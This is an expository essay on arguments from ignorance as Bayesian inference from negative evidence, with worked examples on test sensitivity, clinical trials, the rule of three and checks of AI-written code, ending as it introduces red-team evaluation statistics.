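# Arguments from Ignorance as Inference from Negative Evidence

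## What an argument from ignorance is

An argument from ignorance (in Latin, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*) concludes that something is not so because nobody has found evidence for it, or that something is so because nobody has disproved it. Logic textbooks have long listed it among the fallacies, patterns of reasoning that look sound but are not. Yet doctors, historians and engineers reason this way all the time when they search for something, fail to find it, and conclude that it is not there. Since 2004 a group of psychologists has argued that this is ordinary inference from evidence, and that probability theory can assess how strong it is in each case. People and AI systems now also reason this way when they accept a great deal of AI-written code and text because a check found nothing wrong with it.

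Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare two arguments in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* The first, a textbook favorite, is that ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't. The second is that a drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects. Both draw a conclusion about the world from a failure to show something. Most people would reject the argument about ghosts but accept the one about the drug, at least if they believed someone had looked for side effects.

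The difference between the two arguments cannot lie in their form, so the drug argument must be acceptable because of facts about drugs and the people who test them. In *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), Wagemans recalls a medieval proof that nobody has ever proved that God does not exist, so God exists. Anyone can reply in the same form that nobody has ever proved that God exists, so God does not exist. If the form were enough, both of these contradictory conclusions would follow.

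Critics disagree about what is wrong with the bad cases. Some object that the premises are irrelevant to the conclusion, since whether a claim is true does not depend on what evidence anyone has. Tuzet (2015), writing on legal argument, answers that people ordinarily argue from evidence to truth, and often from the absence of evidence too. Copi's standard textbook, *Introduction to logic*, makes the milder charge of "defective induction," meaning that the premises are relevant but too weak to rely on. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, also call the textbook examples weak rather than unsound, but they locate the weakness in particular cases, such as ghosts, and not in the whole pattern.

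### Three arguments under one name

Part of the trouble is that the name covers several things, which Hahn and colleagues distinguish. In an inference from negative evidence, someone searches for X, finds nothing and concludes that there is no X. The drug argument is an example. In an opposite-polarity argument, someone concludes that X is so because nobody has shown that it is not, as in the ghost argument. A speaker in a debate shifts the burden of proof by making a claim and, when the listener asks for a reason, telling the listener to disprove it.

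The opposite-polarity argument, which moves from a negative premise to a positive conclusion, is not always a fallacy, so polarity alone does not separate bad arguments from good inference from negative evidence. Wagemans takes a fallacious example from the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which accusers at the McCarthy hearings called people Communists because nothing in the files disproved it. But a visitor who sees no notice of closing on a museum's website and concludes that the museum is open also moves from a negative premise to a positive conclusion, and reasons well.

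The debate is about when the absence of evidence gives a good, though defeasible, reason for belief. No one in it holds that the lack of a disproof *proves* a claim. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, sets that reading aside as a plain mistake in deductive logic.

The Latin name comes from John Locke, who meant something else by it. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, Locke (1690) lists four sorts of argument that people use to win assent or to awe their opponents into silence. One is to shift the burden of proof by insisting that the opponent either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. The ignorance is that of the opponent, who cannot think of a better argument. Nobody in Locke's example has searched for anything, and Hinton points out that the passage mentions no lack of evidence and does not use the word "fallacy". Locke explains that this kind of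 argument settles nothing, because the person offering the proof may be wrong even if the opponent is too ignorant to produce a better one. Of the four sorts, Locke thought that only proofs drawn from "the foundations of knowledge or probability" teach us anything.

### Walton's missing premise

Walton wrote about the argument for more than thirty years and defended many instances of it as reasonable. He held that a good argument from ignorance has a further premise, often unspoken. In the 2008 version that Hinton quotes, the premise reads, "If A were true, then A would be known to be true." This premise and the fact that nobody knows A to be true together entail that A is not true, so the completed argument is deductively valid. It also no longer rests on ignorance alone, because the added premise is positive knowledge about how the search works. For instance, Walton accepts the argument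 that the chemical quintozene does not harm humans because nobody has proved that it does. Scientific experiments support this argument, which would be very weak without them.

Hinton objects that this wording doesn't specify who would know or why they would. His own version requires only that it be reasonable to expect that, if the claim were true, reliable evidence of it would be available to us. He writes a matching version for arguments that infer X from a lack of evidence for not-X. Evaluating either kind of argument then means asking whether the evidence really is missing and whether one should have expected it. People usually disagree about the second question, and Hinton acknowledges that no scheme can settle it.

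Some philosophers have tried to do without Walton's premise by calling the argument an inference to the best explanation. In A. J. Kreider's example, the best explanation for a room having no sign of a tiger is that there is no tiger in it. Hinton asks why that is the best explanation, and the only answer is that a tiger would have left signs, which is Walton's premise.

The premise has the right content, but it is too blunt as a yes-or-no conditional. A trial with three hundred patients will almost certainly reveal a side effect that affects one person in ten, and will almost certainly miss one that affects one in ten thousand. Strictly speaking, then, "if the drug had side effects, the trial would have found them" is false, and a valid argument with a false premise gives its conclusion no support. Yet the trial does give some reason to be more confident that the drug is safe. How much reason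 depends partly on how *probable* it was that the search would find the thing. The conditional holds outright only where a source is complete, as programmers suppose of a database under the closed-world assumption. The conditional also leaves out how often a search finds nothing when there is nothing to find, and how likely the thing was before anyone looked. Few people, for example, expect a tiger in the living room before they check. Experiments by Hahn and colleagues suggest that people treat these arguments as a matter of degree.

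Walton also extended the name to precautions. He said that if you do not know that a gun is unloaded, you should assume that it is loaded. Hinton replies that people infer only that the gun *might* be loaded, and act accordingly. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* is more generous, and holds that some arguments based on ignorance are cogent even where Walton's conditional need not be true. Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate belief from action. Even a small chance that the gun is loaded is reason enough not to point it at anyone, without being a reason to believe that it is loaded.

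### The burden of proof

On a rival account, the fault in the ghost argument is that the person who offers it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues count Copi and his co-author Carl Cohen among those who would reserve the name "argument from ignorance" for this move. But Copi and Cohen's 1990 edition defines it more widely, as claiming that a proposition is true "simply on the basis that it has not been proved ...". They bring in the burden of proof for their one exception, the criminal court, where the appeal to ignorance is proper because the law presumes the accused innocent until the prosecution proves guilt.

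The philosopher Gerald Massey objected that an acquittal does not make anyone innocent, and that many acquitted people did what they were accused of. Wreen (2003), in *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance*, defends Copi here, since Copi spoke only of what warrants a verdict of not guilty. But Wreen thinks the ban on all other cases is far too broad, and he notes that some of those cases arise in court. Suppose a lawyer argues that no street lights were working at a certain corner, because there is no good evidence that any were. The presumption of innocence does not help settle this question of fact, and the argument is no better or worse than it would be outside court.

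Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, makes the burden of proof part of a general system. It treats argument as a discussion aimed at resolving a difference of opinion, and a fallacy as a breach of the rules that make a resolution possible. One of these rules is that people who advance a standpoint must defend it on request. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) gives an example of a breach. A speaker says that journalists get more subjective every day, and the listener asks how so. The speaker then invites the listener to argue that journalists are as objective as they used to be.

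Van Eemeren and Grootendorst explain the argument from ignorance through the rule for ending a discussion, under which a party whose defense fails must withdraw the standpoint. The fallacy is to treat the failed defense as proof of the opposite standpoint, which they call "absolutizing the failure of a defense". Wagemans reports that they see two mistakes in it. The doubter takes on a standpoint without accepting the burden of proof that comes with it, and forgets that a discussion can end with neither side's standpoint established.

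The second mistake is a real one, and the ghost argument commits it. But van Eemeren and Grootendorst's account makes the good arguments acceptable only by weakening their conclusions. On their account, scientists who try and fail to refute a hypothesis commit no fallacy so long as they conclude only that nobody has shown it to be false. That conclusion isn't enough for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, who needs some idea of how likely it is to do harm.

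Ordinary speakers recognize a duty to defend what they assert. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* reports an experiment in which 70 Dutch high school students rated the reasonableness of short dialogues on a seven-point scale. They thought it unreasonable for speakers to refuse to defend their own standpoints, though they were more lenient when the speaker had an accepted belief or the status quo on his side. They accepted the refusal when the speaker was accused of something, such as cheating on a partner, and could hardly prove his innocence. The students were judging what speakers owe each other, so their ratings don't show how probable any of the disputed claims is.

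Hahn and colleagues argue that the charge of burden shifting "doesn't explain an argument's weakness, it presupposes it". Even if people who make a claim must give an adequate reason for it when asked, the believer in ghosts has given a reason, which is that nobody has disproved them. A critic who accuses the believer of dodging the burden must already hold that this reason is inadequate. But negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, as with the drug, so the critic still has to explain why it is a bad one here.

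Their own explanation is that our tests have little power to detect ghosts and that ghosts were improbable in the first place. Nobody has a procedure that would establish the absence of ghosts if there were none, so we would expect to lack a disproof almost as much in a world without ghosts as in a world with them. The lack of a disproof is therefore almost no evidence either way, and a person who thought ghosts very unlikely should go on thinking so. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, add that other arguments with the same structure and the same function in a discussion can be quite convincing. A diagnosis based only on the rules of discussion has trouble explaining why.

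The reply shows that the burden of proof does not explain why an argument is weak, but it does not make burdens of proof useless. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, contrast law, where the goal is a practical decision, with critical discussion, where the goal is often just to raise or lower someone's confidence in a claim. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) answers that the law's long experience with burdens still helps in analyzing everyday conversation. It may well help, since a burden of proof can determine who has to speak next and what people should do if the question stays open. The strength of the evidence for the claim has to be measured separately.

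### The argument in probabilities

Suppose an AI system has written a function, a small unit of a computer program. A rater, either a person or an AI model, decides whether to accept it for use. Based on experience with similar code, the rater estimates a 30 percent chance that the function is wrong. The rater then runs a check, meaning any procedure that looks for faults, such as automated tests, a colleague's reading of the code, or a review by a second AI. The check finds no faults. How probable is it now that the function is wrong?

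The 30 percent is the *prior*, the probability of the claim before the rater takes the evidence into account. The probability afterward is the *posterior*. Bayes' theorem connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30 percent makes odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or 3 to 7. In this form the theorem is a single multiplication:

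posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. At exactly 1 the evidence makes no difference. Write W for "the function is wrong" and N for "the check finds nothing", and read P(W | N) as the probability of W given N. Then:

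P(W | N) / P(not W | N) = [P(W) / P(not W)] × [P(N | W) / P(N | not W)]

Two properties of the check fix the last factor. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it reports a fault when there is one. If the function is wrong, the check will therefore find nothing with probability 1 − sensitivity, the miss rate. Its *specificity*, which Hahn and Oaksford call selectivity, is the probability that it reports nothing when there is no fault. For a check that found nothing, then:

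likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Walton's premise is a limiting case of this formula. "If the function were wrong, the check would have shown it" means that the check has a sensitivity of 1, which makes the ratio 0 and lowers the probability of a fault from 30 percent to 0. An empty test suite is the opposite extreme. It never reports a fault, so its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 1 and the ratio is 1. The rater who runs it should still put the probability of a fault at 30 percent, much as the lack of a disproof leaves the probability of ghosts about where it was. Real checks fall between these extremes, and knowing only that a check found no fault isn't enough to tell where it falls.

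## How much one failed search should change a belief

Among 1,000 functions like the one the rater has to judge, a prior of 30 percent means that 300 are wrong and 700 are right. If the check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones (a sensitivity of 0.8) and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the right ones (a specificity of 0.95), it passes 60 wrong functions and 665 right ones. Of the 725 that pass, 60 are wrong, so a clean check lowers the probability that a function is wrong from 30 percent to 8.3 percent.

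The same count gives a general formula. Write h for the prior probability of a fault, n for the check's sensitivity and l for its specificity. A function has probability h(1 − n) of being wrong and passing anyway, and probability (1 − h)l of being right and passing. Once the check has found nothing, the probability of a fault is the share of wrong functions among all those that pass:

P(W | N) = h(1 − n) / [h(1 − n) + (1 − h)l]

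The table keeps the prior at 0.30 and the false alarm rate at 0.05, and varies only the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Wrong functions that pass | Right functions that pass | Chance that a passing function is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 665 | 8.3% |
| 0.30 | 210 | 665 | 24% |
| 0.05 | 285 | 665 | 30% |

A check with a sensitivity of 0.05 finds 15 of every 300 faults. But it flags correct functions at the same rate, so a pass leaves the probability of a fault at 30 percent. If the sensitivity fell to 0.01, below the false alarm rate, a pass would raise the probability to 30.9 percent.

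False alarms matter as well. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong functions but also objects to half of the right ones, a function that passes has a 14.6 percent chance of being wrong, not 8.3 percent, because right functions are often rejected too. The prior can matter even more. If the AI system gets nine in ten functions of some difficult kind wrong, the original check with a sensitivity of 0.8 still divides the odds of a fault by 4.75, but about 65 percent of the functions that pass are wrong.

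### Why a failure to find has to count

Suppose that finding some piece of evidence E would support a hypothesis H. Then looking for E and not finding it must count against H. The proof needs only one line of probability theory, in which ¬E means that the search did not turn up E:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E)

The weights P(E) and P(¬E) add up to 1, so the prior P(H) is an average of the two possible posteriors and lies between them. If both outcomes of the search were possible and P(H | E) is above the prior, P(H | ¬E) must be below it. An essay in Read the Sequences, an online collection on rational thinking, gives this proof. In *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens calls a close relative of this result the "risk principle": if an experiment might support a hypothesis, it might also count against it.

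When a search will probably fail, success can be very informative and failure almost uninformative. The check with a sensitivity of 0.3, for example, raises an alarm on 90 wrong functions and 35 right ones, which is 12.5 percent of the 1,000 functions. An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 30 to 72 percent, while a pass lowers it from 30 to 24 percent. The rise of 42 points and the fall of 6 points balance when weighted by how often each happens, since 0.125 × 42 and 0.875 × 6 both equal 5.25.

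### Bear tracks, and the friend who covers them

Philosophers have tried to spell out when this reasoning applies. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives three conditions.

The first condition is uncertainty, meaning that the person must not already be sure that H is true. The prior also can't be 0, since it could not fall any further. The second is genuine evidence, meaning that E is more probable if H is true than if it is false. The third is total evidence, which requires the person to take everything relevant into account, including what they know about how E comes about.

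Stephens illustrates the conditions with an example about a bear. Someone in a cabin looks out at the snow, sees no bear tracks and concludes that no bear has visited lately. Tracks are more probable after a visit than without one, so their absence counts against a visit. But if a friend staying at the cabin covers up any bear tracks, snow without tracks is just as probable whether or not a bear came by, so it is no longer evidence about whether one did. A person who knew about the friend and still concluded from the clean snow that no bear had visited would be ignoring part of the evidence.

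The friend's habit of covering tracks can weaken the evidence without making it worthless. In an invented example, the prior probability of a visit is 20 percent, and a visiting bear leaves visible tracks nine times in ten. The same clean snow lowers the probability of a visit to 2.4 percent if the friend is not around, and to about 12 percent if the friend covers half of all tracks. If the friend covers every track, the probability stays at 20 percent.

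The conditions also explain why finding nothing is no evidence if nobody looked. A person who never looks out of the window will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as with the empty test suite. For the same reason, Stephens denies that a drug's clean record gives even slight evidence of safety if nobody has looked for side effects. The phrase "no evidence of harm" can describe either a drug that passed a careful trial or one that nobody tested, so the reader needs to know which is meant.

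Planning a search without carrying it out counts as not looking. Strevens imagines an expedition that sets out to dig for fossils. Finding nothing after completing the planned dig is a result. But if the truck breaks down on the way to the fossil fields, the expedition also comes back with nothing, and nobody would count this against the existence of the fossils. Similarly, a test suite that crashes before its first test reports no failures, but this isn't evidence that the code works.

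Stephens adds that the argument shows which way a belief should change but not by how much, and that other evidence may still outweigh it. United Nations inspectors looked for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and found none. This counted against there being any if, as is plausible, the inspectors were more likely to find suspicious buildings if the weapons existed. How strongly it counted depends on how much the existence of weapons would have raised the chance of finding such buildings.

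### Comparing an alarm with a pass

People often find a positive result more convincing than a negative one. For example, "this drug is toxic because a test showed a toxic effect" seems a better argument than "this drug is safe because a test showed no toxic effect." To work out when this is right, Hahn and colleagues compare the probability that each conclusion is true given its result.

After an alarm, the probability that there really is a fault is hn / [hn + (1 − h)(1 − l)]. After a pass, the probability that there really is none is (1 − h)l / [(1 − h)l + h(1 − n)]. Both have the form a / (a + b), and such a fraction is larger when a is larger relative to b. So the alarm is the more conclusive of the two results when

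hn / [(1 − h)(1 − l)] > (1 − h)l / [h(1 − n)]

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives the condition in its final form:

h²n(1 − n) > (1 − h)²l(1 − l)

The check has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. If the prior probability of a fault, h, is 0.5, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is about 0.012, so an alarm is more conclusive than a pass. An alarm makes a fault 94 percent probable, while a pass makes its absence only 83 percent probable. At the earlier prior of 0.30, the left side drops to 0.014 and the right side rises to 0.023, so a pass is more conclusive. An alarm then makes a fault 87 percent probable, and a pass makes its absence 92 percent probable. For this check, the two results are equally conclusive at a prior of about 35 percent.

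Hahn and colleagues focus on a prior of 0.5, where the condition reduces to n(1 − n) > l(1 − l). This holds whenever the specificity is higher than the sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. They report that many clinical and psychological tests meet both requirements, which would justify the common preference for positive results. But whether the preference is justified depends on the prior as well as the test, and a rater who mostly sees good code does not have a prior of 0.5.

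How certain a result leaves the rater differs from how much evidence it provides. If the prior probability of a fault is 0.30, a pass from the useless check (sensitivity 0.05) leaves a 70 percent probability of no fault, and an alarm leaves a 30 percent probability of a fault. The pass leaves the rater far more certain, but neither result changes the probability of a fault. The likelihood ratio measures how much a result changes the odds. For the check with a sensitivity of 0.8, an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 16, while a pass divides them by 4.75. The alarm is stronger evidence at any prior, even where the pass leaves the rater more certain.

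### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

If the proof above is right, this popular saying is false whenever a search could have turned up supporting evidence. The saying's history includes such a case. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the earliest known use to 1895, when geologists were arguing about how boulders that did not match the local rock had reached parts of England. Most thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors, and asked where the terminal moraine was, the ridge of debris that a glacier pushes up at its front. Thomas Sheppard answered that the lack of a moraine would not mean there had been no ice sheet, and credited the saying to the geologist Dugald Bell.

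Two years later Bell argued from absence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the boulders. Bell replied that such a sea would have left traces in countless places across the country, and that the few supposed traces more likely had other causes. He also considered and rejected the idea that later glaciers could have wiped the traces away. In the terms used here, Bell was arguing that the search had high sensitivity.

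The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument both Brewer and Strevens discuss, concludes that the saying is literally false but often nearly true. His main example is a search for a fossil intermediate between two living species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, so not finding one must count against that hypothesis. But organisms rarely fossilize, and people rarely find the fossils that do form, so a failed search counts against it only very slightly. When the difference is this small, Sober writes, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

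We can put numbers on this with a simpler question, whether a particular intermediate form ever existed. Suppose the prior probability that it did is 50 percent, and a dig would have a one in a thousand chance of finding a fossil if it did. Finding one would show that the form existed, while an unsuccessful dig would lower the probability to 49.97 percent.

Strevens reads the saying differently. He suggests it really means that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, because scientists want evidence whose weight they can agree on. How much an unsuccessful dig counts against the intermediate form depends on the miss rate, the probability that the dig would miss the form if it had existed. That in turn depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its remains might have fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Competent scientists can hold very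 different views on these matters, so they will agree that the failure counts against the form, but not on how much. Strevens thinks that agreement on the direction alone is worthless, because scientists still can't tell whether the form probably never existed or whether they have not looked nearly hard enough.

The chance of a successful dig is just as uncertain as the miss rate, since the two add up to 1, but Strevens argues that this uncertainty often cancels out of the likelihood ratio for a find and not out of the ratio for a failure. Suppose that an intermediate form certainly existed if the two species share an ancestor, and had a 20 percent chance of existing otherwise. Let f be the probability that a fossil forms and the expedition finds it, given that the form existed. The likelihood ratio for a find is f / 0.2f, which is 5 whatever the value of f. The ratio for a failed dig is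 (1 − f) / (1 − 0.2f), which is 0.99 if f is 1 percent and 0.12 if f is 90 percent. A failed dig could therefore be almost no evidence against shared ancestry or strong evidence against it, depending on f.

Strevens points out that, on this reading, no amount of fruitless searching would ever be scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the searchers had covered every place it could be. He calls this "rather extreme", and says that he is interpreting the saying, not defending it. The result is extreme because this reading requires people to agree on a single number. Raters who know only that the sensitivity of their check is between 0.3 and 0.8 can still agree that a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 30 percent to between 8.3 and 24 percent, which is enough for some decisions. With code, people can sometimes measure the miss rate instead of guessing it, by planting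 faults and counting how many the check finds.

Brewer has a different complaint about Sober's view. Geologists who study when plate tectonics began can hardly expect to find much, since the traces are billions of years old. Yet some of them, such as Robert Stern, treat the lack of certain rocks before about a billion years ago as evidence that plates were not moving then. Brewer defends the practice on pragmatic grounds, since taking the absence seriously pushes geologists to investigate the assumptions behind it, such as how fast erosion destroys each kind of rock. This is a good reason to do research but not to believe the conclusion. Stern himself argues in the ordinary way, by trying to show that the rocks would have survived and hence that the search was sensitive. He observes that the abundances of the various rocks rise and fall together over time, and reasons that they would not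 if erosion had destroyed most of the record, because erosion affects each kind differently.

### Trials too small to find anything

Statisticians repeat the saying for a more practical reason. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) complain about how doctors read clinical trials. Researchers compare two treatments and compute a P value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if the treatments were equally good. If the P value exceeds 5 percent, they call the difference "not significant", and others call the trial "negative", as though it had shown that there is no difference.

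A trial that finds no significant difference between two treatments is often too small to have reliably detected one. In a sample of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference between the treatments. Altman and Bland give the example of a trial comparing octreotide and sclerotherapy, two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that number, the trial had a 5 percent chance of producing a significant result if the difference they were looking for existed. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

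The formula explains what went wrong. Statisticians call the sensitivity of a trial its *power*, and the usual threshold for significance gives a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A trial with 5 percent power is therefore the useless check from the table, because it had a 95 percent chance of finding nothing whether or not the difference existed. A trial with 90 percent power and the same threshold would be good negative evidence. A non-significant result would lower a 50 percent prior probability that the difference exists to about 10 percent.

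Altman and Bland's advice fits the Bayesian account well, though they do not use it. They recommend asking first whether anyone has collected data at all, and then looking at the estimated size of the effect and its uncertainty instead of a bare P value. Ignoring this has led to deaths. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack, only five found a significant benefit, but pooling the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 percent. Doctors had taken a long time to appreciate this because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

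Stephens suspects that the saying is popular partly because of this problem. A researcher who knows that a trial rarely raises false alarms may wrongly assume that it also rarely misses anything, but you can't work out the miss rate from the false alarm rate alone.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed the main non-Bayesian account of these inferences. It builds on frequentist statistics, which uses probability to describe how often a method would lead to error and generally assigns no probability to the hypothesis. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two requirements for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must have been a high probability that the hypothesis would have done less well on the test if it were false. When both requirements are met, the hypothesis has passed a *severe* test.

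The claim that a function has no fault passes severely only if the check would very probably have reported a fault had there been one, which requires high sensitivity. When a method had little or no chance of finding a flaw, Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) gives an example from Duke University, where over a hundred patients signed up for trials of cancer treatments that a computer model was to choose for them. A student reported that the developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those on which the model did best. With the failures removed, their validation could hardly reveal any. Researchers at another center kept the test data separate, as the method requires, and found that the model predicted no better than chance.

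A Bayesian would say the same about the Duke validation and the octreotide trial. Neither search would have found a problem even if there had been one.

Mayo also argues that a non-significant result can support a conclusion. Suppose engineers test whether the mean temperature of a body of water exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit by averaging 100 readings. The average has a standard error of 1 degree, and they will announce an excess only if it reaches 152. It comes out at 151, which is not significant. If the true mean were 153, the average would have exceeded 151 about 98 percent of the time, so the result is good evidence that the true mean is below 153. If the true mean were 151, the average would have exceeded 151 only half the time, so the result is poor evidence that the mean is below 151, and even poorer evidence that it is below 150. On this account, a failed search is good evidence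 against effects large enough that it would probably have detected them, but not against smaller ones.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has pointed out that a negative result can fit the alternative better than the null, even when the test had a good chance of detecting that alternative. Mayo discusses his point in *How Not to Corrupt Power* (2018), a chapter of the book. An average of 151.6 would also fall short of significance, though the test had an 84 percent chance of detecting a true mean of 153. But 151.6 fits 153 slightly better than 150 because it is closer to 153. Mayo replies that the negative result supports only the claim that the mean is not much above 153, not the claim that it is exactly 150. For a Bayesian, the case is an instance of Stephens's third condition. Someone who hears only "not significant" should favor 150 over 153 by about six to one, while someone who sees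 the actual average should lean slightly toward 153. Anyone who has the details must use them, including the doubts a code reviewer lists after reporting no faults.

The accounts begin to differ on what the evidence has to rule out. Mayo criticizes tests based on the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio of two chosen hypotheses, because the two may leave out most of the possibilities. One white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90 percent of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out 30 percent or 60 percent. Likewise, a function that runs without crashing gives a huge ratio in favor of "it is correct" over "it crashes immediately", but the run does little to rule out subtler faults. Mayo notes that this problem affects Bayes factor tests, not Bayesian inference as a whole. The formula for a passing function avoids it by comparing "no fault"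 with "some fault", but requires an average sensitivity over every possible kind of fault.

A deeper disagreement is about whether a researcher's plan for stopping an experiment matters. Bayesians who accept the likelihood principle hold that once the data are in, only the probability of those data under each hypothesis matters, so it makes no difference whether the researcher had fixed the size of the experiment in advance or had meant to stop when they liked the result. Mayo holds that it does make a difference, because a researcher who may keep going until the result looks good has a high chance of being misled. Much of this worry disappears when the evidence includes how people obtained it. If a developer reruns an unreliable test until it passes and reports only the last run, they would have reported a pass whether or not the code had a fault, so a Bayesian who knows this will ignore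 the report. If the developer discloses every run, the two schools can still disagree about whether the stopping plan matters.

Mayo and Bayesians disagree most clearly about priors. Mayo describes a student, Isaac, who passes a battery of college-readiness tests. An unready student has a 5 percent chance of passing, and a ready one almost always passes. But Isaac was drawn at random from Fewready, a town where only one student in a thousand is ready. The tests looked for gaps in his preparation and found none, so the result is negative evidence. Their sensitivity to unreadiness is 0.95, and by Mayo's standard the hypothesis that Isaac is ready has passed a severe test. By Bayes' theorem, passing raises the probability that he is ready about twentyfold, from 0.1 percent to 2 percent, so he is still almost certainly not ready.

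Mayo does not dispute the arithmetic, but denies that it measures how well anyone has tested the claim about Isaac. The proportion of ready students in a town is not the probability that one particular student is ready, and we partly choose which group to count. Isaac also belongs to the group of students who took certain courses, or who have certain parents, and using a different group changes the number without any change in his performance. This is a real difficulty, and it applies equally to a rater who gets a prior of 30 percent from "similar code" and has to decide what counts as similar.

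Still, if a college admitted every student from Fewready who passed, about 98 percent of them would be unready. A rater deciding whether to accept code likewise needs to know how many of the accepted functions will be wrong. Severity does not provide that number, because a claim can pass a good test and remain improbable. Mayo stresses that a claim can also be probable without having been tested well. For example, a function with a 5 percent prior probability of being wrong is still 95 percent likely to be right after passing an empty test suite.

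## Searching longer, searching wider and shared blind spots

A rater who wants more assurance than one clean check gives can run the check again, point it at code that nobody has examined yet, or bring in a different kind of check. To compare these options, suppose that no check ever raises a false alarm and that the prior probability of a fault is still 30 percent. Right functions then always pass, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is simply the miss rate, m, and the probability of a fault after a clean result is

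P(W | N) = 0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7)

### Repeating a check

Write s for the sensitivity of one check, and let n now stand for the number of checks. If each check has the same chance of catching a fault whatever the other checks did, a fault gets past one check with probability 1 − s, past two with probability (1 − s)², and past all n with probability

m = (1 − s)^n

When a check has a sensitivity of only 0.5, one clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 30 to 17.6 percent. Two lower it to 9.7 percent, five to 1.3 percent and ten to 0.04 percent. If the checks are independent, ten clean results are stronger evidence against a fault than one clean result from a check that catches 99 percent of faults.

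Often people run something many times and want to know how frequently it fails. Suppose a function gives the right answer on n randomly chosen inputs. If it fails on a share p of all such inputs, it had a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through the run without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run, set this probability to 5 percent:

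(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 percent.

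*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% from one series to another.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the chance of failure is the same in each, and that somebody would notice every failure. It applies to future use only if the trials resemble that use. Tests that a programmer writes by hand are not a random sample of what users will enter, so passing 300 of them does not justify the 1 percent bound on the failure rate for users. "95 percent confident" means that if the rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not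 mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound, because assigning a probability to the rate requires a prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior matters here. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is at most 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A Bayesian who initially treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gets practically the same bound, 3/(n + 1). But nobody believes beforehand that a new contrast agent is as likely to harm most patients as to harm few. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior with the old agent's rate as its mean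 and a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.75 percent, and they get a bound of 0.11 percent.

The lower bound depends heavily on that prior, and 167 patients without a reaction can do little to correct a wrong prior. Winkler and colleagues also find that several priors that statisticians regard as neutral give very different bounds in this case, some of them close to zero. Anyone who reports a bound after observing no events should therefore say which prior, if any, they used.

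A cautious bound can also mislead when people use it in another calculation. Winkler and two colleagues discuss a newborn, the daughter of one of the three, who was the first to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound, 3 in 13,000, as the test's false alarm rate gives her about a 2 percent chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3 percent, so overstating the false alarm rate to be safe makes the disorder look less likely.

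### Clean results about rare harms

AI companies test their models by sending them harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what a count of zero means. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing, but the arithmetic is simple and anyone can repeat it.

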